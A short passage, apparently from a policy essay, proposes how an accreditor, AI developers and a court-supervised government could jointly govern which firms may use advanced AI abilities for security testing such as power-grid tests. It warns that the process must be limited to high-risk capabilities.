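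These arrangements can work together. The accreditor could check a firm's identity, skill and permission to test, and developers could monitor what the firm does afterwards. The government could object when it has specific intelligence, which the law would require it to show to a judge. A few weeks of review would be reasonable for a request to test a power grid. Applying the same process to everyone who runs a coding agent overnight would overwhelm the accreditor and the court, so the law would also need to limit which AI abilities justify it.
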